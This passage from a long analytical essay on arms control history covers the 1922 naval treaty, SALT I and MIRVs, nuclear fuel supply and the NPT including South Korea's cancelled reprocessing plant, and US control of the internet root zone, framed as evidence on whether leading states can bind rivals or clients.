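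Hughes gave up less than this suggests. He believed that Congress would not pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. At the 1936 meeting, General Stanley Embick said the Army considered the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral William Standley noted that the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them. Washington might still have changed its mind as relations with Japan worsened. Norman Davis, who chaired the meeting, thought that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability that did not hold.

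### What American codebreakers knew

While Kato was negotiating, a small, secret American bureau in New York was reading his instructions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* recounts how Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, solved the Japanese diplomatic code and ran the bureau, which produced several thousand translations during the conference. The most important was of a message sent on 28 November and decoded on 2 December, in which Tokyo told Kato to avoid a clash with Britain and America and authorised him to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later.

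This eased Fearon's problem of private information, because Hughes could learn that Japan would settle for 60% while it was demanding 70%. But the NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the bureau's output "of mixed importance", because some translations arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. Kato was also discussing 60% with Hughes on the day the bureau decoded the message. The codebreaking probably helped Hughes resist a compromise between 60% and 70%. It didn't cause Tokyo to set its minimum at 60%, and Kato still got his freeze on fortifications.

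### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty limited warships other than capital ships and carriers to 10,000 tons each and their guns to 8 inches, but it did not limit how many a country could build. Navies soon treated the maximum as a standard design. Britain began five cruisers of a new class at about £3 million each, and the other powers built their own. *Treaty Cruiser* says the limits unintentionally replaced the contest in capital ships with "a new arms race". Hughes had originally proposed total limits for these smaller ships, but they were dropped at the conference because France refused to accept them alongside its low battleship allowance.

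The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in the summer of 1927 to close the gap but failed to agree. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. At London in 1930, they settled the dispute by setting separate limits for heavy and light cruisers, and they also limited destroyers and submarines. Article 1 of the London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the building holiday for capital ships to the end of 1936.

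Japan got better terms in London than it had in Washington. It received about 70% of the American allowance in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The leader's share shrank over time, roughly as it should in the two-period bargaining example. Many Japanese naval officers still regarded the treaty as a humiliation, because it limited Japan to about 60% in heavy cruisers.

The treaty did not limit naval aircraft. Hughes had left them out because navies could easily adapt certain types of commercial aircraft, which made it impractical to set a number. The treaty limited aircraft carriers but let each country convert two capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. The *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both on Hughes's 1921 list of Japanese ships to scrap, became carriers and took part in the December 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, where their aircraft helped sink battleships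 that the treaty had allowed the United States to keep.

### Japan leaves

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Hirosi Saito wrote that his government wanted to end the system of ratios and abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible. He also said that Japan would discard half its navy if the three countries adopted a common upper limit, according to the Press Association's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. A common limit would have given Japan equal numbers while preserving its geographical advantage. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security rather than equal armaments (Hull (1934), *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

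Japanese delegates walked out of the next naval conference on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and British leaders took this calmly because they expected to win any arms race that followed. The treaty expired at the end of the year, ending limits on capital ships that had been in force for a little over 13 years.

The strategic bargain still served Japan's interests. Its economy was still much smaller than that of the United States, and it had benefited from the freeze on fortifications. In 1936 Japanese officials still wanted that freeze renewed, which suggests that they knew its value. But different people now made the decisions. Kato and Takahashi had treated limits as a way to avoid a race that Japan could not afford. The naval leaders of the 1930s wanted the race, and they secretly built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world. In February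 1936, rebellious soldiers murdered Takahashi, who was still resisting higher military spending.

A leading state can thus bind a rival's government on sensible terms and still lose the agreement when others take over that government. More generous terms might have strengthened the moderates in Tokyo, but equality in battleships would also have made Japan stronger in the war that the militarists later started.

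### How missile defence and multiple warheads work

The missile talks of 1969 to 1972 concerned two American advantages that interacted with each other.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar to track incoming warheads and fires interceptors to destroy them. Such a system can weaken nuclear deterrence, even though it can look purely defensive, because deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country could fire back after a first strike had destroyed most of its arsenal. A country facing such a defence therefore has a reason to build more missiles, even if it has no wish to attack.

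An attacker can also put more warheads on each missile. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries a small manoeuvring stage above its main rockets. This stage changes course after each release, so one missile can send warheads to several targets. The defence then needs an interceptor for each warhead, and the attacker can add warheads far more cheaply than whole missiles.

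MIRVs also make striking first more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, a country that fires everything destroys about 800 silos, leaving it with no missiles and its enemy with about 200. With three warheads per missile, it can aim two warheads at every silo using only 667 missiles. This destroys about 960 silos, leaving the attacker with 333 missiles and its enemy with about 40.

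### Missile defence becomes a bargaining chip

The Soviet Union had already begun to deploy interceptors around Moscow. The United States had better radars, computers and interceptors, and in 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed to deploy them in a system called Safeguard. The Senate let it go ahead that August by one vote.

According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, at first wanted a limited defence against accidental or small launches, and especially protection for American missile silos in the northern Great Plains, rather than tight limits on ABM systems. Congress funded two ABM sites.

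By 1972 the government had less to protect in the talks than it had hoped. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), American briefing notes from the month the talks ended, acknowledged that Congress would not approve the full Safeguard system "under any circumstances". Even a reduced version with four sites tended to attract support only as a bargaining chip. Better protection for silos was still a concept, years away from deployment.

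Soviet leaders could follow these arguments in Congress but could not be certain how they would end, and they had reason to fear American engineering. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected President Johnson's suggestion to limit missile defences. By 1970 Soviet negotiators wanted an agreement on defences alone. The Americans insisted on linking it to limits on offensive missiles, and in May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work on both. This sequence supports the view that Safeguard gave the United States leverage, but does not prove it, since Soviet officials may also have concluded that their own defences worked badly and would be expensive to expand.

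### What the two sides limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes one as a treaty of unlimited duration on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems and the other as a five-year freeze on some offensive forces.

The ABM Treaty banned each side from building a missile defence of its whole country. Each could have two sites, one near its capital and one near a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where it shut down its system in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air,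 in space or on mobile land launchers, and it restricted where each side could put large radars.

The Interim Agreement, which contained the freeze, limited launchers. The United States kept its 1,054 silos for long-range missiles, while the Soviet Union kept about 1,600. Each side could add submarine launchers if it retired older ones, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The higher Soviet numbers reflected what each side had already built or started. American officials could accept them because the United States had MIRVs and the Soviet Union did not.

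Both countries verified the agreements with "national technical means", which mostly meant satellites. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide their forces. Satellite images could show silos, submarines under construction and large radars, but not how many warheads were inside a missile, so the freeze covered only what both sides could count without inspectors.

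### Why MIRVs stayed out

The United States had a chance to seek a ban on MIRVs between first testing them in August 1968 and starting to deploy them in June 1970. Ships, aircraft and radars could monitor missile tests from outside Soviet territory, so a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to verify if both sides had adopted it before either had a working system. Once a country had finished testing, it could fit MIRVs to its missiles unseen.

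In April 1970 each side proposed a ban that suited its own position. The American version would have stopped testing and deployment and required on-site inspection. The United States had been testing for 20 months and the Soviet Union had not started, so this would have preserved the American lead in knowledge. The Soviet version would have stopped production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Neither government accepted the other's proposal, and they reached no compromise.

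The freeze still allowed the Americans to put more warheads on each missile. They then put three on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. The United States could now send roughly 6,600 warheads to separate targets with these missiles, without adding any launchers.

The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them around 1975. Many Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, so the Soviet advantage in launchers that Washington had accepted became more worrying. By the late 1970s American strategists feared that Soviet MIRVs could destroy most of the Minuteman silos in a first strike. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

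### Whether a leader trades a real advantage

Maurer (2022), in *Competitive Arms Control*, argues that American leaders had a central aim in the talks of steering nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was ahead. He says Nixon, Kissinger and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, balanced this aim against the wishes of officials who wanted cooperation, while giving Congress a coherent reason to support the policy. His earlier essay, *The Purposes of Arms Control*, cites the ABM Treaty as an agreement that served disarmament, stability and advantage at once.

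The *Special SALT Brief* makes much the same argument as Maurer, claiming that the United States was "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own". MIRVs and a planned new submarine missile would both go ahead. The brief was written to defend the agreement, which was a reason to make it sound like an American victory. But its description matches the terms, since the freeze covered the launchers that the Soviet Union was building quickly and did not cover MIRVs.

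The American lead in missile defence helped to secure a lasting limit on Soviet defences and a temporary one on Soviet launchers, in exchange for giving up a system that Congress was unwilling to fund in full. But the same history also supports the less encouraging view that leading states seldom trade an advantage while they still have one. Washington gave up the programme with weak political support and kept the one that worked. Hughes had similarly traded away Pacific bases that he did not expect to get.

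The 1922 warship limits are the best evidence that a leading state may give up a real advantage. The United States scrapped ships on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, although it could have had the strongest fleet in the world if it had kept paying. This suggests that a leader may accept a limit when keeping its advantage is expensive and the limit would leave it reasonably secure. The United States had less reason to give up MIRVs in 1970, because they were ready, they were cheap compared with new missiles, and the armed forces wanted them.

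*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center working paper, calls Nixon and Kissinger's decision to continue with MIRVs their "MIRV mistake" and argues that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a large build-up of strategic weapons. The criticism is fair as far as American policy goes, because the United States gained a lead of about five years and then faced the same weapon on larger Soviet missiles. It is harder to show that the two sides could have agreed on a ban. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a technology before mastering it, while American engineers kept what they had learned from their tests. Stalin faced a more severe form of this problem in 1946. An American offer in 1968 to stop testing would have had a better chance than the 1970 offer.

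### How the missile limits ended

The freeze on launchers expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would go on respecting it while they negotiated a replacement. SALT II, which they signed in 1979, would have capped the number of missiles with MIRVs, but the Senate never approved it. The two sides still mostly kept within its limits until 1986, when President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by them.

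The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inside its borders, where the treaty did not allow one. Satellite verification worked, and the United States found the radar in 1983. Soviet leaders first claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. After six years of pressure, they admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

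By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia was much weaker, and President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. He gave the required six months' notice, and the United States withdrew from the treaty on 13 June 2002, ending it. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles and had never entered into force. The United States had kept to the limit while its rival could match it in an arms race, and left when the limit constrained it more and the rival had less power to respond.

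## Nuclear fuel supply and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the plan for international ownership of atomic energy failed in 1946, the United States tried a more modest approach. It helped other countries build reactors, sold them fuel, and asked for promises and inspections in return. This restrained countries fairly well when they depended on American help, but much less when they could manage without it.

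### Why fuel and bombs come from the same plants

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by separating out the slightly heavier atoms of uranium-238.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To raise that share to 4%, the level used in reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 825 of the heavier atoms. To get from 4% to 90%, the level used in bombs, it has to remove only about 167 more. A country that can enrich its own reactor fuel can therefore make bomb material with the same kind of equipment and comparatively little extra effort.

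The other route to a bomb starts with used fuel. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb.

A country that has reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plants can generate electricity without being able to make weapons. The United States could therefore sell reactors and enriched fuel while keeping enrichment and reprocessing to itself. Until the 1970s it was the only large seller of enriched uranium outside the communist world. Its customers also had to keep buying fuel, because a reactor needs a fresh supply every year or so, whereas an AI chip works for years after delivery.

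### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

President Eisenhower announced the new approach, called Atoms for Peace, at the United Nations in December 1953. Over the next few years, the United States signed agreements with dozens of countries. It typically supplied a research reactor and fuel, and the recipient promised to use them peacefully and allow inspections. Many agreements also required American consent before the recipient reprocessed the fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over the inspections, known as safeguards.

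The programme also trained scientists and spread knowledge useful for weapons. In the RAND Corporation study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks the programme probably accelerated proliferation, although it also led to many of today's controls. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

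The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned these separate deals into a general one. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament, so other members give up the option of building nuclear weapons immediately, while the nuclear powers keep theirs indefinitely. A member can leave on three months' notice.

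The United States could not have got the Non-Proliferation Treaty without the Soviet Union, which particularly feared a West German bomb. In the mid-1960s the US government was considering a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, including West Germany. It dropped the idea, and the two governments then agreed on a text.

Countries that gave up the bomb also wanted protection. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if a nuclear power attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty. This promise offered little protection against a country with a veto. American alliances gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea stronger protection, which Washington could also threaten to withdraw.

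### How South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, the country's authoritarian ruler, began to doubt that the Americans would defend him and secretly started a nuclear weapons programme. The historian Se Young Jang identifies the withdrawal as a major catalyst for the programme, in research cited in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents. The fall of South Vietnam in the spring of 1975 may have made Park more determined.

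*South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes the country's plan to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and reprocessing technology from the French company Saint-Gobain. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, so a buyer needs no enriched fuel. American officials also thought used fuel was easier to divert from them than from ordinary reactors.

By July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul suspected that South Korean defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. In January 1975 US intelligence estimated that within ten years the country could have a bomb and missiles to deliver it. Washington and Ottawa began by tightening the legal limits. Canada's pressure during negotiations over its reactors helped to persuade Park to ratify the NPT in April 1975. In June the United States claimed that its existing nuclear agreement with South Korea gave it a veto over reprocessing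 fuel from American-built reactors, and Seoul soon accepted the claim. Canada secured a similar veto over fuel from its own reactors.

Washington still opposed the plant. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, told a South Korean visitor that the main concern was having a plutonium facility in the country at all, however good the safeguards. The plant could produce about 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for roughly three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. If Park bought it, he could later leave the treaty and start using it for weapons. The United States was asking him to give up the capability because it did not trust a promise about how he would use it.

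South Korea refused in September and again in October. Its officials said the plant was for study and training, offered to let Americans inspect it, and asked why Japan could reprocess fuel when South Korea could not. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, replied that Japan did not border North Korea. He also warned that Seoul was risking an American loan for Kori-2, its second US-built power reactor. A few days before the first refusal, Sneider had sent a cable, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing Plans* (4 September 1975), reporting the deputy prime minister's warning that further pressure would probably lead to a very serious confrontation with Park.

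In November two senior State Department officials, Philip Habib and Winston Lord, recommended making the threat more explicit. In *Korean Reprocessing* (1975), they proposed telling Seoul that it would lose $249 million in reactor credits if it went ahead, and that future nuclear cooperation could be seriously affected. They ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, stopping private nuclear trade or threatening the alliance, but they wanted American officials to say that cancellation was vital to the "overall bilateral relationship".

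Congress helped make the threat credible. Its committees had warned the administration that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless South Korea cancelled the plant, so Park could not be sure of getting the money even if he persuaded the administration to back down. Habib and Lord suspected that Park was partly bluffing and that he expected the Americans to give in.

Habib and Lord also disagreed with Sneider about how to let Park retreat. Sneider wanted to propose a delay of two or three years and indicate that Washington understood South Korea's interest in an eventual weapons option. Habib and Lord thought this would condone the weapons programme and invite blackmail whenever the United States wanted to withdraw troops. As a fallback, they preferred a five-year delay with no mention of weapons. Another bureau questioned how far Washington could go in pressing an NPT member to abandon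 a small plant that might have had a peaceful purpose.

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger approved the tougher approach on 2 December. Eight days later, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications" if the purchase went ahead. A cable in the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) shows that Seoul was moving towards cancellation by 14 January 1976. The deputy prime minister wanted more time and assurances of American help, and he worried about losing the Canadian reactor agreement, which had a signing deadline of 26 January. Sneider answered that cancelling the French contract would allow American cooperation and remove any problem with Canada.

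Park ended the negotiations with France that month and suspended the weapons programme in December 1976, according to a CIA report that the Nautilus Institute discusses in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. He gave up the plant that would have let him separate plutonium, but he kept his access to foreign reactors, fuel and credit.

Backing down was also easier for Park because he did not have to admit seeking a bomb. The Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) summarises research by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who argues that governments caught seeking a bomb are more likely to comply if they can deny ever breaking the rules. South Korea had always said the plant was for research, so it could present the cancellation as a decision about cost.

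It is unclear from the documents which threat mattered most. Losing the reactor credits was the clearest penalty, but the CIA concluded that Park ended the French talks to avoid friction in the alliance. He had started the programme because he feared that the Americans might leave, so they had little need to state that threat explicitly.

The same fear limited what pressure could achieve. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memo by Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff, predicted that South Korea would probably defer the plant but still have its basic reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. The Pulitzer Center dates the end of the official programme to President Carter's later decision to drop a plan to withdraw all American troops. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA's dates, unless Park stopped most of the work in 1976 but kept the option open until he felt safer.

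The limit has mostly held, although South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium and enriched a little uranium in earlier decades. South Korea has also won better terms. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park Robyug, 2025) describes the 1974 nuclear agreement with the United States as one-sided and its 2015 replacement as a major change. The new agreement recognised South Korean research on pyroprocessing, a form of reprocessing that does not separate pure plutonium, and allowed the country to send used fuel abroad for reprocessing. Burr cites South Korean estimates that the country could now make a testable bomb in six to nine months.

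### New suppliers weaken the American position

The pressure on South Korea worked partly because other suppliers cooperated. France agreed not to object to cancellation if Saint-Gobain got back the roughly $4 million it had spent. If France had offered to finance the plant and some reactors, the American threat to withhold credits would have been much weaker. French companies and South Korean officials were discussing reactor sales in the autumn of 1975. Habib and Lord acknowledged that the availability of other suppliers reduced American leverage.

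In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new orders for enrichment because it had committed all its capacity, and it made some existing foreign contracts conditional. These decisions gave customers who had built their energy plans around American fuel reason to doubt that it would arrive. They also had alternatives. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had formed the enrichment consortium Urenco, France was leading another, Eurodif, and the Soviet Union had started selling enrichment services to Western Europe.

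Brazil had bought its first power reactor from an American company but turned to West Germany for the next ones. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, with up to eight reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States tried and failed to prevent the reprocessing sale, but it helped secure stricter safeguards. Habib and Lord noted that strict American export rules had played a significant part in losing the Brazilian market, and that some people considered the policy self-defeating because the United States lost influence as well as sales.

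A buyer could also use help meant for peaceful uses to make a bomb. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the agreement gave Canada little power to check that it did. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It had never signed the NPT, so it had not broken that treaty.

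### Why suppliers formed a group

If only one supplier insists on strict conditions, it may lose the sale to a less demanding competitor, and the buyer still gets the technology. Suppliers might all prefer that none of them sell reprocessing plants, but each has a reason to sell if it expects the others to. They needed common rules so that none of them could win business by asking for fewer safeguards.

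In 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had not joined the NPT, so the group could not rely on the treaty alone for common rules. The members agreed to require safeguards and promises of peaceful use for listed exports, and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

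The rules were weaker than the United States wanted. In a follow-up memo, Lodal and Elliott told Kissinger that French and West German opposition would leave the controls on reprocessing looser than those in the West German–Brazilian agreement, and much looser than those the United States wanted for South Korea. They had already warned that South Korea might later buy a reprocessing plant from another supplier under the agreed rules, and that American companies would demand the right to sell on the same terms.

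France announced in December 1976 that it would approve no new exports of reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. But competition between suppliers did not end. When a new American law cut off fuel for India's Tarapur power station because India would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, France took over the supply in 1982. The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a whole did not make such safeguards a condition of major nuclear exports until 1992, and in 2008 it exempted India at the urging of the United States.

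### Measuring threats that nobody has to carry out

In the late 1970s Congress passed laws to cut aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards, which made American sanctions much more predictable. The sanctions the United States then imposed have a poor record of stopping weapons programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because it leaves out countries that never started a programme.

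Suppose 20 governments are considering building a nuclear bomb. Sixteen depend heavily on American trade, aid or protection, and the threat of losing these persuades them not to start. The other four have little to lose, so they go ahead, and they continue even after the United States imposes sanctions. A researcher who looks only at sanctions that were imposed will count four failures out of four and miss the 16 governments that the threat stopped, a problem statisticians call a selection effect.

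Miller studied which countries started nuclear weapons programmes as well as which ones stopped under sanctions, and asked whether dependence on the United States made a country less likely to start. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred new ones. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did so afterwards, and that not starting one was closely correlated with dependence on the United States.

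South Korea stopped a programme that had already begun, but it is only an apparent exception because Park started before the new laws, when a government could reasonably hope that Washington would ignore the programme. The strength of the American reaction probably surprised him. A leader who started in 1985 would have known about the penalties and decided to accept them. Taiwan also started a programme in the earlier period and gave way under American pressure, most decisively in 1988.

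The correlation is harder to interpret than the logic. Countries that depend on the United States often have American protection as well, and may not want a bomb because they already feel safe. This makes it difficult to separate statistically the effect of the protection from the effect of the threat of losing it. The number of new programmes could also have fallen because most of the interested countries had already tried. Still, the South Korean documents show a government changing course under the kind of pressure that Miller describes.

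### Cooperation between the superpowers

American threats would have been weaker if the Soviet Union had been willing to help countries that the United States punished. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the two superpowers acted somewhat like companies that collude to keep others out of a market. A client that wanted a bomb could not easily escape pressure from one superpower by turning to the other.

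The United States and the Soviet Union had learned that allies with nuclear weapons were harder to manage. France built its own bomb and left NATO's military command in 1966. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s but withdrew its help as relations broke down, and China still tested a bomb in 1964.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that coercion alone would have been too great a burden for the superpowers, which could punish a few countries only because most others complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of collusion in how the two governments negotiated and enforced the NPT. Data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules also supported their predictions. They conclude that the arrangements substantially reduced proliferation, while earlier studies had found little effect.

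This is some evidence that rivals can bind each other. The United States gave up the option of sharing nuclear weapons more widely with its allies, and the Soviet Union gave up a way of causing trouble for Washington. Each could occasionally have gained in the short run by arming an ally. But they gave up little, because neither wanted its allies to have independent nuclear forces, and both countries kept adding to their own arsenals.

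### Clients accepted limits that rivals refused

The countries that could already make nuclear weapons got very different treatment from South Korea.

| Country | What the United States could withhold | What the country accepted |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Troops, reactor credits and fuel | No weapons and no reprocessing plant |
| West Germany | NATO protection | No weapons, but it kept its enrichment industry |
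| Soviet Union | Very little | A ban on helping others get weapons, but no limit on its own |
| France and China | Little that would have changed their plans | Nothing under the treaty until 1992, then membership as nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Fuel and technology, which it could partly replace | Safeguards on some facilities, but not the treaty |

China denounced the NPT as discriminatory and stayed out for more than two decades. France also refused to sign but said it would behave as if it had. Both joined in 1992 as recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they did not have to give up any weapons. They promised not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons and, like the other three nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate towards disarmament.

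China's membership was still useful to the United States because the treaty prohibited transfers like the bomb design that American officials believed China had given Pakistan in the early 1980s. But when China accepted the treaty's rules in 1992, it already had its own arsenal, and the treaty protected its position against newcomers. The NPT is therefore weak evidence that a leading state can persuade a rival to stay behind it. It is much better evidence that a leading state can restrain a client, especially if other potential patrons and suppliers will not help that client.

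### Countries that never wanted the bomb

Most of the treaty's members were never likely to build nuclear weapons, because many were too poor and others had no enemy that would justify the cost. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Brazil's navy minister of the early 1980s, who said that building a bomb there "would be stupid" because the country faced no threats. Kennedy's forecast was only a guess, so the gap between it and the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today cannot show how much the treaty achieved. Statistical tests of the treaty's effect have the same problem.

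But more than 30 countries have at least explored the nuclear option, and some of those that stopped, including South Korea, had serious enemies and the means to continue. Uninterested members also contribute in the way Coe and Vaynman describe, because their compliance leaves the superpowers with fewer countries to coerce. And a country may have no interest in a bomb partly because it expects its neighbours not to get one. When an American official briefed a Japanese diplomat on the South Korean plant in 1975, the diplomat replied that a real possibility of a South Korean bomb would pose a "serious problem for Japan". Japan had signed the NPT but did not ratify it until 1976.

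## American control of internet addresses and encryption

American influence over nuclear fuel weakened when other countries began to sell it. The United States seemed to have a stronger position on the internet, because almost everyone used the same master list of domains and the US government had final approval over changes to it. The United States also led in encryption software in the 1990s, and tried to limit what other countries could get.

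### What the root zone is

Computers on the internet find each other by numeric addresses, and the domain name system translates names into those addresses. When someone types example.ru into a browser, the browser asks a resolver for the address. The resolver is a computer that usually belongs to the person's internet provider. If it has no recent answer stored, it asks a root server where to find .ru. The root server replies with the addresses of the .ru servers. One of those directs the resolver to the servers for example.ru, which supply the address.

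Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers. These servers all work from one short file called the root zone, which lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .ru, and the servers that answer for it. If someone deleted .ru from the file, every name ending in .ru would become hard to reach once resolvers' cached answers expired. But the file is public and anyone can copy it.

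Until October 2016, each change to the root zone file went through two American organisations and one US government agency. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, received requests from the operators of top-level domains and checked them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, then authorised the change, and the company Verisign edited and published the file. NTIA (2014) described its part as "clerical and administrative", with no judgment about content. In November 2014, NTIA received 47 requests to change the root zone file, 30 to change the directory of contacts, and 22 to create a top-level domain or transfer one to a new operator, and it answered all of them within 24 hours.

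| Decision | US government's power before October 2016 |
|---|---|
| Adding, deleting or transferring a top-level domain | Its approval was necessary |
| Changing the servers listed for .ru or .com | Its approval was necessary |
| Who managed the root zone, and on what terms | It awarded the contract and set the terms |
| Registering a name such as example.ru | None through the root zone |
| What a website published, or which sites a country blocked | None through the root zone |

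Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* says there is no record of NTIA ever failing to approve a root zone change that ICANN had decided on. A critic in CircleID's *NTIA reveals how it manages the root zone* replies that NTIA could have ignored ICANN and sent its own instructions to Verisign, and that Congress or the president could have ordered it to do so. The critic adds that the root server operators had no formal legal duty to use the changed root zone file.

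The lack of refusals is weak evidence that Washington's power to refuse did not matter, because ICANN could avoid sending requests that Washington disliked. In August 2005 the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay its decision on .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, after thousands of Americans complained. Several other governments also objected. ICANN rejected the domain the next year and did not approve it until 2011.

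### How Washington kept control in 1998

For years one engineer, Jon Postel, managed the top level of the internet's naming system under US research contracts. He wanted to transfer control of it to a global institution, with help from the Internet Society and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. According to Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the US government stopped him by threatening criminal penalties.

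In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight root servers to take their data from his computer instead of the official source. They did so because they trusted him, and he later reversed the change under American pressure. The root was authoritative only as long as the operators and the world's internet providers chose to follow it.

Later that year ICANN took over the work under a contract with the Commerce Department. Farrell and Newman describe the department's position as an "implicit veto", meant mainly to stop other governments and international organisations from taking ICANN away from the private sector. The Clinton administration said it would end its oversight by September 2000. It did not, and in June 2005 the Bush administration announced that the United States would keep its role in authorising root zone changes.

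### Other governments ask for a share

The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, took up the dispute over American control of internet addresses. China, Brazil, Iran and others objected that one government had authority over a system that every country used. In September 2005 the European Union also proposed a larger role for governments, which the United States strongly opposed.

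The compromise in Tunis left ICANN in place. Other governments got an annual Internet Governance Forum, which could discuss policy but not make it, and a vague promise of "enhanced cooperation" among governments. The agreement also said that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain. This gave governments a political assurance against what they had most reason to fear, that Washington would delete their domains, but the United States kept the power to do so.

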